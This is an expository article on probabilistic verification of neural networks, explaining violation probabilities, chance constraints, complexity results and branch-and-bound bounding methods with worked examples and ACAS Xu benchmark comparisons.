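# How often a neural network violates a safety property: probabilistic guarantees, and optimising the risk over input distributions

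## Safety properties, input distributions and the violation probability

A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which a training procedure fits to examples. Engineers use neural networks to steer aircraft away from each other and to recognise objects in front of cars, and in these applications they need evidence that the output stays within a range they regard as safe. In neural network verification, researchers look for this evidence by analysing the trained network mathematically. The classic problem is to determine whether any permitted input leads to an unsafe output. In probabilistic verification, the problem is to determine how often unsafe outputs occur when the inputs follow a given probability distribution. Even if some permitted inputs lead to unsafe outputs, these may occur very rarely, and people can compare their frequency with the risk they are willing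 to accept.

### The network, the safe set and the input distribution

Most of the work concerns feedforward ReLU networks, which pass an input vector through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer maps its input h to ReLU(Wh + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases, and the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), is applied to every component. The last layer has weights and biases but no ReLU. The network computes a continuous function that divides input space into regions and follows a single linear formula on each. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the size of the network. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for airborne collision avoidance, each with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

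A safety property separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and the safe set S contains the outputs that satisfy it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual form, in which S consists of all outputs y with Cy ≥ a for a fixed matrix C and vector a. Each row of C gives one linear inequality. If there is only one, it can be built into the last layer, as in *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025), so that the network has a single output whose sign shows whether the property holds. For several inequalities, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes an extra layer that reduces them to one margin, which is positive exactly when the property holds. The extra layer also handles properties that are not of the form Cy ≥ a. For instance, Property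 2 of ACAS Xu requires that the score for "clear of conflict" never be the highest of the five when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, so at least one of four inequalities must hold, rather than all of them.

The input distribution P is the probability distribution from which the inputs are assumed to come. It might be a normal distribution that models sensor noise, or a uniform distribution over small changes to one photograph. An input x violates the property if f(x) lies outside S, and the violation probability is the total probability of such inputs:

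v(P) = P(f(x) ∉ S).

The chance constraint requires P(f(x) ∈ S) ≥ 1 − p, or equivalently v(P) ≤ p. *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses this formulation. With p = 0.05, a network passes if at least 95% of its inputs, weighted by probability, give a safe output. People choose the risk level p, while v(P) is determined by the network and P.

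### A network small enough to solve by hand

For example, the network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x) has one input and one hidden neuron, and its output is safe when f(x) ≥ 0. The output is 3 for x ≤ 0 and 3 − x for x > 0, so an input violates the safety property exactly when x > 3.

Let x follow the standard normal distribution N(0,1), with cumulative distribution function Φ. The violation probability is then v = 1 − Φ(3) ≈ 0.00135, or about one input in 741. The network meets the chance constraint at p = 0.01 but not at p = 0.001.

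Worst-case verification over all real inputs returns "unsafe", with x = 4 as a possible counterexample, since f(4) = −1. Over the interval from −3 to 3, it returns "safe". Neither answer gives the violation probability, 0.00135. Li and colleagues say that ordinary methods, which compute the range of outputs over a bounded set of inputs, can hardly handle normally distributed inputs because these have no upper or lower limit.

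### Three quantities that resemble the violation probability

Worst-case safety over the whole input space implies v(P) = 0 for every P, but the converse is false. P may put no probability where the violations lie. Under a uniform distribution on [−1, 1], for example, the example network has v = 0 but is still unsafe at x = 4. The violating inputs may also form a set too small to have positive probability. For example, g(x) = ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(3 − x), which equals |x − 3|, violates the strict requirement g(x) > 0 only at x = 3. A worst-case verifier must return "unsafe", although the violation probability under N(0,1) is exactly zero. This cannot happen with the requirement f(x) ≥ 0 under a normal distribution. Because f is continuous, a violation at one point implies violations throughout a small interval around it, and every interval has positive probability. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues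 (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, equate a violation probability of zero with the classical notion of a verified network, but later concede that counterexamples can lie on a set of probability zero. Their definition allows such counterexamples because it counts the boundary case as a violation.

Test-set error is the share of wrong answers on a finite set of labelled examples not used in training. It differs from the violation probability because an answer can be wrong without being unsafe. A test set is also only one sample, so it can miss violations. In the running example, about half of test sets of 500 draws from N(0,1) contain no input that violates the property. Even far larger samples can miss rarer violations. Webb and colleagues drew ten billion random inputs for each of 172 properties that a small collision-detection network can violate,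 and found no violation for eight of them. P may also describe conditions that the test data lack, such as noise. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) cite the well-known finding that networks with good results on a large test set can react incorrectly to slight changes in their inputs.

The third quantity has a confusingly similar name. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) studies networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. It defines "probabilistic safety" as the probability, over the weights, that every input in a set T gives an output in S. The inputs have no distribution. A Bayesian variant of the running example is w − ReLU(x), with w drawn from N(3,1). On T = [0, 4] this network is safe for every input when w ≥ 4, which has probability 1 − Φ(1) = 0.159. On T = [0, 2] it is safe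 for every input when w ≥ 2, which has probability 0.841. Probabilistic safety is therefore a worst-case notion over inputs, combined with uncertainty about the weights, whereas for v(P) the network is fixed and the input varies.

### What an answer permits one to conclude

A certain bound is proved, so it cannot fail through bad luck in sampling. If a method proves v(P) ≤ U and U ≤ p, the chance constraint holds. If it proves v(P) ≥ L and L > p, the constraint fails. If L ≤ p < U, the bounds are too loose to show whether the constraint holds. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call algorithms that produce such bounds "sound". Wang and Tsiotras call a method "complete" if it confirms every chance constraint that holds.

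A bound with confidence 1 − δ rests on random samples. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs from N(0,1), runs the example network on each, and sees no violation. (With the true value of 0.00135, this happens about one time in four.) If v were above 0.0046, the probability of seeing no violation in 1,000 samples would be below 1%, so the tester may report v ≤ 0.0046 with confidence 99%. This means that if the tester repeats the procedure many times with fresh samples, at most about one report in a hundred will be false. The 99% is not the probability that this particular network is safe. Both p and δ are small numbers and easy to confuse, but p limits how often the network fails in use, while δ limits how often the test gives a false bound. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound". They acknowledge that these methods are more efficient, but prefer bounds that hold with certainty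 when the stakes are high.

Some methods return an estimate with no guarantee. In one trial, on a network with random weights and heavy-tailed inputs, Pilipovsky and colleagues computed a 23.6% probability of a safe output, where brute-force sampling gave 27.9%. The required level was 95%, so the network failed on either figure. In the running example, however, an error of 4.3 percentage points would be far larger than the violation probability itself, which is 0.135%. Such estimates can help an engineer compare designs or decide where to look more closely, but they cannot establish that v(P) ≤ p without a bound on their error.

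### Why the exact value is hard to compute

The exact violation probability for one neuron took one line to calculate, but nobody knows an efficient general method for large networks, and there are strong reasons to doubt that one exists.

Worst-case verification is already hard. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, and networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is slow. Here the solution is an input that violates the property, and one pass through the network confirms it. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer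 and a single output.

If the inputs lie on a finite grid and are all equally likely, the violation probability v(P) is the fraction of grid points that violate the safety property. In the running example, with a grid from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.01, 200 of the 1,001 points exceed 3, so v is just under 0.2. Marzari and colleagues call this fraction the violation rate and prove that counting the violating points is #P-complete.

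The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, rather than deciding whether one exists. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count shows whether there are any solutions. Counting violating inputs is #P-complete, which means that every problem in #P can be efficiently translated into it. A fast algorithm for counting violating inputs exactly would therefore give a fast exact algorithm for every problem in the class, including counting the ways to colour a map with three colours. No such algorithm is known, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

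The proof, in the appendix to *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, starts from logical formulas. A formula of the type known as 3-SAT is a list of n clauses, each of which joins up to three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". A solution makes every clause true. The matching network has one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and three building blocks:

- The expression 1 − x negates a variable.
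- For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- The output is the sum of the n clause values.

Let the safety property be that the output stays below n. An input violates this property exactly when it satisfies the formula. With k variables and all 2ᵏ inputs equally likely, v(P) is therefore the number of solutions divided by 2ᵏ.

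This hardness applies to computing v(P) exactly. A moderate number of random samples is enough to estimate v(P) to within a percentage point with high confidence, regardless of the number of inputs. However, sampling cannot reliably distinguish a formula with one solution among 2⁵⁰ assignments from a formula with none.

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) had already established #P-hardness for binarised networks, whose inputs take only the values −1 and 1. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting is also hard for narrow networks with one input and three neurons per layer, provided they have many layers. It packs n true-or-false values into a single number by writing it in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. For n = 2, the four admissible inputs are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. On such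 a set, counting the inputs with output zero is #P-complete, and deciding whether more than half of them give zero is complete for PP, the class of majority questions. The paper leaves open whether these two results carry over to inputs anywhere between 0 and 1. The running example is easy because it has only one neuron per layer. Its output can only rise or only fall as the input grows, so the violating inputs form a single half-line and v(P) follows from one value of the cumulative distribution function.

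Boetius and colleagues caution that #P-hardness does not determine which problems are solvable in practice. It concerns the worst networks of each size. Still, the first exact counter, by Marzari and colleagues, was slow even on small networks. It took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and with five inputs it reached the 24-hour limit every time. This is why most methods aim for bounds or estimates.

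### Whether a small risk is good enough

Webb and colleagues argue for using the violation probability because most applications neither need full verification nor can get it, and most have some acceptable level of risk. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never errs, and a network good enough for the task would probably be too large to verify, yet the manufacturer has to decide whether to deploy it. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, object to the worst-case standard itself because it gives equal weight to all inputs within a certain distance, although some of them hardly ever occur. When nobody is acting maliciously, they argue, a violation on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable. (Their own property concerns pairs of nearby inputs, whose outputs should also be close.)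 Training against worst-case perturbations also reduces accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes such training as overly conservative and proposes tolerating errors on a small proportion of perturbations in exchange for better accuracy.

A yes-or-no answer also carries little information. Property 2 fails in 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and a worst-case verifier gives the same answer for all 34. Marzari and colleagues suggest that violation rates would let an engineer pick the safest network, but their published bounds are too loose to rank the five networks for which they report intervals with 99% confidence. The lowest interval starts at 0.45% and the highest ends at 5.22%, but all five contain the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so the five rates could be equal.

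All these arguments assume that inputs are drawn at random from P, but an adversary chooses them. Someone who wants the example network to fail can submit x = 4 and succeed every time, even though the violation probability under P is only 0.00135. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) points out that defenders usually do not know the distribution of malicious inputs, so they have to reason about the worst case. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training with random perturbations improved robustness to random perturbations but left worst-case robustness near zero. One can model the attacker within the framework as someone who chooses P.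 If they choose the distribution that always yields x = 4, then v(P) = 1.

So the right standard depends on where the inputs come from. Engineers who have measured their sensor noise need a bound on v(P), and the verdict "unsafe over all real numbers" is of no use to them. When a system takes inputs from strangers, the proper goal is worst-case analysis over the permitted inputs, and a low v(P) is at most a supplement.

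Even without an adversary, P is an assumption. Mangal and colleagues expect the true distribution to be unknown in most cases, and propose using a standard one in its place to "infer useful information". How useful that information is depends heavily on the tails. If the standard deviation in the running example is 2 where the analyst assumed 1, v rises almost fifty times, from 0.00135 to 0.0668. Interpreting a probability per input also requires knowing how many inputs there are. At one input per second, 0.00135 means about 117 violations a day.

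## Bounds that hold with certainty

A tight enough bound on v(P) is sufficient to decide whether a chance constraint holds, and nobody expects an efficient way to compute v(P) exactly for large networks. Most methods that prove such bounds enclose the network between two linear functions of the input, because it is easy to compute how often a linear function falls below zero. If the enclosure is too loose, the methods split the problem into parts and enclose the network again on each part, where it is closer to linear.

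### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation takes a region of inputs, usually a box, and produces two linear functions such that

aᵀx + b ≤ f(x) ≤ cᵀx + d for every x in the region.

In a ReLU network only the ReLUs are nonlinear, so only they need an approximation. Let t be a neuron's preactivation, the input to its ReLU, and suppose t lies between l and u throughout the region.

- If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(t) = t.
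- If u ≤ 0, then ReLU(t) = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its ReLU then lies below the straight line u(t − l)/(u − l), which joins its values at l and u, and above any line αt with α between 0 and 1.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. It writes f as a linear function of the last hidden layer and replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on f, it uses the lower line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and the algorithm repeats the step until it reaches x. It computes the limits l and u by applying the same procedure to each neuron in turn, from the first layer onwards. CROWN, the version that several of the tools below use, picks α separately for each neuron. Every replacement is a valid inequality, so the final bounds hold for every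 input in the region. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls these bounds "sound but inexact".

In the running example f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x), the preactivation is x itself. On the interval [−5, 5], the upper line is (x + 5)/2. ReLU enters f with a minus sign, so

f(x) ≥ 3 − (x + 5)/2 = (1 − x)/2.

This bound is exact at both ends of the interval and loosest at the bend, x = 0, where it gives 0.5 although the output is 3. The lower line with α = 1 gives the upper bound f(x) ≤ 3 − x.

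### From a linear bound to a tail probability

Wherever aᵀx + b ≥ 0, the output f(x) is also at least 0. An input in the region can therefore violate the property only if aᵀx + b < 0, and

v(P) ≤ P(aᵀx + b < 0) + P(x lies outside the region).

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, turned worst-case bounds into probabilities in this way. If x follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then aᵀx + b is also normal, with mean aᵀμ + b and variance aᵀΣa. The first term is then a Gaussian tail probability:

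P(aᵀx + b < 0) = Φ(−(aᵀμ + b)/√(aᵀΣa)).

In the running example, (1 − x)/2 has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/2, so it is negative with probability Φ(−1) = 0.159. Inputs fall outside [−5, 5] with probability below one in a million, so the certified bound is v ≤ 0.159. This is almost 120 times the true value of 0.00135 and too loose to confirm even p = 0.1. The upper function 3 − x gives a much tighter lower bound on v, 0.00135 less a negligible correction for inputs beyond 5, which is enough to refute p = 0.001. If the algorithm had chosen α = 0, the upper function would have been the constant 3 and the lower bound would have been zero.

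The choice of region matters as much as the choice of α, because a narrow region gives tight linear bounds but leaves more probability outside. On [−10, 10] the same calculation gives v ≤ 0.99997, which is worthless. On [−3, 3] the linear bound becomes (3 − x)/2, which is never negative there, so the bound on v is just the probability outside the interval, 0.0027.

For inputs that are not normal, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean. Suppose the inputs are independent, symmetric about their means and never more than ε away from them. Let m = aᵀμ + b be positive. Then

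v ≤ exp(−m²/(2ε²‖a‖₂²)),

where ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. For a risk level of 0.0001 the inequality requires m ≥ 4.29 ε‖a‖₂. Worst-case verification requires m ≥ ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. With 784 coefficients of equal size, one for each pixel of a small image, ‖a‖₁ is 28 times ‖a‖₂. Random noise largely cancels out across the pixels, while an adversary can push every pixel in the harmful direction.

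This suggests that a network could tolerate about 6.5 times as much random noise as adversarial noise. The measured gains are much smaller, because a larger ε also makes the linear bounds looser. Weng and colleagues tested networks for MNIST (handwritten digits of 784 pixels each) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, accepting a risk of 0.01% raised the certified ε by 76%, from 0.0316 to 0.0556. On a seven-layer CIFAR network, it rose by only 10.6%, to 0.00209. Accepting a risk of 95% there would raise it only to 0.00210, because the linear bounds are so loose.

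The paper calls 99.99% a "confidence", but the figure is 1 − p for p = 0.0001 and does not come from sampling. The label may have caused some confusion, since Boetius and colleagues contrast their certain bounds with PROVEN, while Wang and Tsiotras class PROVEN as analytical and sound. The theorem supports Wang and Tsiotras's classification for bounded inputs.

PROVEN computes a single enclosure and never splits the problem, so it cannot tighten an enclosure that is too loose. Wang and Tsiotras tried it on 60 very small random networks, of which 49 met a 95% chance constraint. It confirmed nine of the 49 and refuted none of the other 11. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gets narrower limits l and u by estimating them from samples. It certifies up to 3.31 times as much noise as PROVEN, but its bounds hold only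 with a stated confidence, which was 99% or more in the experiments. Branch and bound also tightens the enclosure, and its bounds still hold with certainty.

### Splitting the input space

PV, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, works as follows, restated here for the violation probability:

1. Start with one branch, the whole input space, and the trivial bounds 0 ≤ v ≤ 1.
2. Select the branches with the largest probability, in batches so that the hardware can process many at once.
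3. Bound the output on each selected branch by linear bound propagation.
4. If the lower bound on the output is at least 0, the whole branch is safe, so subtract its probability from the upper bound on v. If the upper bound on the output is below 0, the whole branch violates the property, so add its probability to the lower bound on v.
5. Split every undecided branch in two along one of the inputs and go back to step 2. Stop when the bounds on v show whether v ≤ p.

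PV uses a special rule for infinite branches. If an input is unbounded in both directions, PV cuts it at 0. It cuts a half-line [s, ∞) at 2s or 1, whichever is larger. In the running example, this produces the following decided branches.

| Branch | Output | Verdict | Bounds on v so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−∞, 0] | 3 | safe | 0 to 0.5 |
| [0, 1] | 2 to 3 | safe | 0 to 0.159 |
| [1, 2] | 1 to 2 | safe | 0 to 0.0228 |
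| [4, ∞) | −1 or less | violates | 0.00003 to 0.0228 |
| [2, 3] | 0 to 1 | safe | 0.00003 to 0.00135 |
| [3.5, 4] | −1 to −0.5 | violates | 0.00023 to 0.00135 |

PV can confirm p = 0.01 as soon as it has decided [2, 3]. To refute p = 0.001, it needs three more cuts, at 3.25, 3.125 and 3.0625, which raise the lower bound to 0.0011. The leftmost piece always stays undecided because it contains both the safe input x = 3 and violating inputs, but each cut roughly halves its probability.

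Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability if the output lies exactly on the boundary of the safe set with probability zero. PV therefore settles every chance constraint except one where v(P) equals p exactly. The proof also requires that the algorithm eventually selects every branch and cuts every input. The rule that performed best in practice cuts the input that seems likely to tighten the bounds most, but it does not guarantee that every input is eventually cut. Cutting the longest side every few steps restores the guarantee at similar speed. The bounds are valid under either rule, but the choice affects whether PV is guaranteed to finish.

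The algorithm needs an input distribution with a formula for the probability of any box. Suitable distributions include independent inputs with known cumulative distribution functions, mixtures of such distributions, and Bayesian networks, which use a graph to describe dependence between variables. Correlated normal inputs also work, because an extra linear layer at the front of the network can generate them from independent ones.

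In a test on Property 2 of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks, with uniformly distributed inputs, PV ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor and produced these bounds on the violation probability:

| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
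| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact value | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |

An exact counting tool needed between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network. The intervals obtained after one hour do not overlap, so they rank the three networks with certainty, and they show that only network 4,9 meets a risk level of 1%. On another ACAS Xu task, involving small changes to 25 reference inputs, PV took 21 seconds on average, while the earlier tool SpaceScanner took 33 minutes on better hardware.

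Boetius and colleagues tested PV on a benchmark they built from US census data, checking whether an income classifier favours one sex. With up to seven input variables PV finished within 30 minutes, but with eight it exceeded the one-hour limit. The size of the network hardly mattered, even at 10,000 neurons. Boetius and colleagues caution that larger networks were no more accurate on these data and may not have had a more complicated boundary between their two answers.

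Boetius and colleagues originally assumed a bounded input space for PV. They added the rule for infinite branches in a January 2025 revision and presented the work at ICML later that year under a new title, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*.

### Cutting along the safety boundary

Halving a box ignores where the boundary between safe and violating inputs runs. Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the UAI conference in August 2026, try to place the cuts near it. They call their boxes probabilistic hulls. The sides of a hull follow the axes of the normal input distribution, so its probability is a simple product. The algorithm repeatedly takes the undecided hull with the highest probability and does the following:

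1. It draws sample inputs from the hull and runs the network on them.
2. If it finds both safe and violating samples, it draws more and mostly keeps those whose outputs are close to the edge of the safe set.
3. It fits a regression tree to the samples. Such a tree predicts a number by a series of threshold questions about single inputs, so its leaves are boxes. Here each question separates inputs with high safety margins from inputs with low ones.
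4. It applies CROWN to every leaf and marks the leaf as safe, violating or undecided.

The samples only determine where the cuts go, and CROWN supplies the proof for each box. An unlucky sample can therefore loosen the final bounds but cannot make them wrong.

The main comparison is with ProbStar, which avoids approximation by enumerating the linear regions of the network. ProbStar describes a set of inputs by linear inequalities and computes how each layer transforms it. Whenever a neuron's preactivation can have either sign on the set, ProbStar splits the set in two. Each final piece lies in one region where the network is linear, so the violating part of the piece is also defined by linear inequalities, and ProbStar computes its probability under a normal distribution. The running example has only two pieces, x ≤ 0 and x > 0, but a network with 300 hidden neurons, such as those in ACAS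 Xu, could have 2³⁰⁰ sign patterns. In practice ProbStar drops pieces with very low probability, so it gets an interval instead of an exact value.

Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks on Property 2 with normally distributed inputs. Their certified lower bounds on the probability of a safe output range from 0.913 to 0.985. Four of the nine are shown here, with running times for parallel computation.

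| Network | Hulls: safe probability | Time | ProbStar: safe probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.985–1.000 | 47 s | 0.934–0.997 | 316 s |
| 4-1 | 0.962–1.000 | 155 s | 0.915–0.999 | 347 s |
| 3-7 | 0.924–1.000 | 386 s | 0.912–0.998 | 465 s |
| 4-7 | 0.913–0.979 | 382 s | 0.879–0.979 | 436 s |

The hull method gives the narrower interval on all nine networks. At p = 0.05 it confirms the chance constraint for four of them, and ProbStar confirms it for one. But ProbStar gives the tighter upper bound on the probability of safety for eight networks, so it is better at proving that violations occur. For network 1-6, ProbStar proves a violation probability of at least 0.28%, while the hull method's lower bound on that probability is zero to six decimal places.

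The intervals are wide because the algorithm stops once every undecided hull has a probability of at most 0.00001, and thousands of these hulls can remain. The interval for network 3-7 is 0.076 wide, so at least 7,600 undecided hulls remained.

A basic branch-and-bound method timed out after two hours on all nine networks. This is weak evidence about PV at its best, because the baseline always halved the longest side, whereas PV's own experiments used the better rule. The authors also tuned their settings on network 1-6, which had the best result in the table. Nine further networks were trained to imitate the ACAS Xu ones but used a smooth function in place of ReLU. ProbStar cannot handle such networks. The baseline reached its 30-minute limit on them seven times, and the hull method never did.

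The rocket lander is harder. Its network has nine inputs and controls the engines of a simulated Falcon 9 booster landing on a platform at sea. Two properties require it to counteract a tilt to the right or to the left. Li and colleagues checked both properties on two networks and obtained intervals of width 0.65, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.08 in 13 to 34 seconds. ProbStar's widths were 0.72, 0.83, 0.55 and 0.36, and it took 117 to 225 seconds. The improvement is large, but the intervals are still too wide to certify the controller. Even the narrowest cannot certify a safe probability above 0.92, so none of the four can confirm a 95% requirement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still suffers from the "curse of dimensionality" in the worst case.

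Another line of work bounds the input distribution as well as the network. A probability box is a pair of curves that bound the cumulative distribution function from above and below, so it can represent inputs whose distribution is only partly known. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) starts from an existing method that propagates these boxes through ReLU networks, whose bounds it describes as guaranteed but conservative.

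### Splitting on the sign of a neuron's input

Worst-case verifiers for large networks usually split on neurons instead of inputs. They divide the problem by the sign of an unstable neuron's input t, into t ≥ 0 and t < 0. In each case the ReLU is linear, so it needs no approximation. Boetius and colleagues considered this promising for probabilistic verification but pointed out that the condition t ≥ 0 cuts input space at an angle, so the branches are no longer boxes and their probabilities take a lot of computation.

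Wang and Tsiotras took this route with BaB-prob. A branch is now a list of sign conditions, such as "neuron 4 has t ≥ 0 and neuron 9 has t < 0". For each branch the algorithm bounds the probability that the conditions hold and the output is safe:

- For the lower bound, it counts only inputs where the linear bounds prove both the sign conditions and the safety of the output.
- For the upper bound, it counts every input where the linear bounds do not rule this out.

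Both bounds on a branch are probabilities that several linear inequalities hold at once. Summing them over all branches gives bounds on the safe probability of the whole network. If these do not determine whether the chance constraint holds, the algorithm takes the branch with the widest gap between its bounds, splits it on an unstable neuron and recomputes the linear bounds. When a branch has no unstable neurons left, its two bounds are equal. Because a network has finitely many neurons, the procedure ends with the exact value if it has not stopped earlier. This makes BaB-prob sound and complete for ReLU networks. Unlike PV, it needs no exception for the case where v(P) equals p exactly.

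In the running example, BaB-prob needs only one split, at x = 0. For x < 0 the output is always 3, so the branch contributes 0.5 to the safe probability. For x ≥ 0 the output is exactly 3 − x, so the safe part is 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 and contributes 0.49865. The total is 0.99865, which gives v = 0.00135. BaB-prob can stop there because it can measure the safe part of a mixed branch. PV also splits at 0 first, but it must keep splitting because it counts only branches that are entirely safe or entirely violating.

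The order of the splits matters, and Wang and Tsiotras tested two rules for choosing it. The simpler one splits neurons in order from the first layer. When it reaches a neuron, the signs of all earlier neurons are already fixed, so the linear bounds on that neuron's preactivation are exact. The other rule uses a score from worst-case verification that estimates how much a split would tighten the bound on f. It skips neurons whose sign the linear bounds would leave undetermined with probability above 0.01.

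Wang and Tsiotras describe BaB-prob as the first branch-and-bound method for probabilistic verification that splits preactivations. *PREMAP* (2024) is a precedent for uniform inputs. It approximates the set of safe inputs with polytopes that lie inside it, and checks whether they fill a required share of the input region's volume. The paper proves that this check is sound when the algorithm splits inputs, and sound and complete when it splits on ReLU signs.

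### Why the number of inputs matters

Wang and Tsiotras compared BaB-prob with PV and their own reimplementation of PROVEN. In the image tests, they added normally distributed noise to 30 correctly classified images per network and asked whether there was at least a 95% probability that the correct label would still score higher than one randomly chosen wrong label. They also used networks from VNN-COMP 2025, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each tool had 120 seconds per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for some of the networks.

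| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, in layer order | BaB-prob, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 70.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 56.7 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 32 channels | 784 | 23.3 | 0 | 53.3 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 100 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3.3 | 0 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
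| VNN-COMP: ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2 | 92.5 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| VNN-COMP: linearizenn | 4 | 20.0 | 100 | 95.0 | 81.7 |
| VNN-COMP: cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0 | 91.7 | 100 | 100 |
| VNN-COMP: safenlp (text) | 30 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| VNN-COMP: CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49.0 | 7.0 | 52.0 | 57.0 |

A verifier based on semidefinite programming ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 problem.

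With hundreds of inputs, PV often does worse than PROVEN, which does not split at all. The boundary between safe and violating inputs is a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, and boxes that touch it stay undecided. Suppose all boxes have the same size and the boundary depends on every input. To shrink the undecided share to about 1%, the sides must be about a hundredth of the original length, and the surface then passes through roughly 100ⁿ⁻¹ boxes, where n is the number of inputs. That is 100 boxes for two inputs, 10⁸ for five and 10¹⁶ for nine. PV and the hull method need far fewer boxes than this because they use large ones away from the boundary, but the number still grows exponentially with n. They would have the same problem even with a linear network if its boundary ran at an angle to the axes, whereas PROVEN and BaB-prob would handle that network with a single formula.

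The computation needed to split on neurons depends instead on how many are unstable. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ branches, whatever the number of inputs. Weak noise on an image leaves many neurons with a fixed sign, so k can be manageable even in a large network. ACAS Xu, by contrast, has only five inputs but 300 hidden neurons, and there PV solves almost twice as many problems as BaB-prob.

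The number of inputs does not fully explain the results, because BaB-prob solved all the cersyve control tasks, which have only two to five inputs, and PV did not solve them all. PV was also at a disadvantage in these tests. Boetius and colleagues designed it to process many branches in parallel, but Wang and Tsiotras let it process only four or eight at a time, although they had used batches of 16,384 in their check on very small networks. Larger batches might have improved PV's results on problems with few inputs, but they could hardly make up for the growth at 784 inputs.

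### How certain the bounds are

The proof that BaB-prob is sound assumes that the algorithm computes the probability of each branch exactly. In their experiments Wang and Tsiotras estimated these probabilities by sampling, because exact calculation takes too long when the noise has many dimensions. The decisions in the table above therefore carry a confidence, although the theory promises certainty. With N samples for each probability and an estimated safe probability that exceeds the required 1 − p by a margin g, the confidence is at least

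1 − exp(−N g² / (2V + 2g/3)),

where V is the sum of q(1 − q) over all branches and q is the branch's lower bound. When the network fails the constraint, g is the shortfall and q the upper bound. The authors used N = 100,000 and report that the confidence exceeded 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the problems solved. They also counted a problem as solved if time ran out with a lower confidence.

The formula gives much less confidence when v is close to p than when the margin is wide. In the running example at p = 0.001, g is only 0.00035. If the estimate matched the true value, 100,000 samples would refute the constraint with 98.5% confidence, and 99.99% would take about 220,000. The formula also covers only one check, but the algorithm checks after every split and stops at the first success. Over a thousand checks, error probabilities of 0.0001 each could add up to 0.1. Most of the reported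 confidences may be high enough to remain adequate despite this, but a strict guarantee would have to account for the repeated checks.

When inputs are unbounded, every method has to account for the probability outside a bounded region, because linear bounds on an unstable neuron require one. PV keeps the outermost branches in its list, and their probability stays in the gap between the lower and upper bounds on v until PV decides them. Li and colleagues start with a box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. They count the rest as neither safe nor violating, which widens their interval by less than 0.00001. Both approaches keep the bounds valid for the original distribution.

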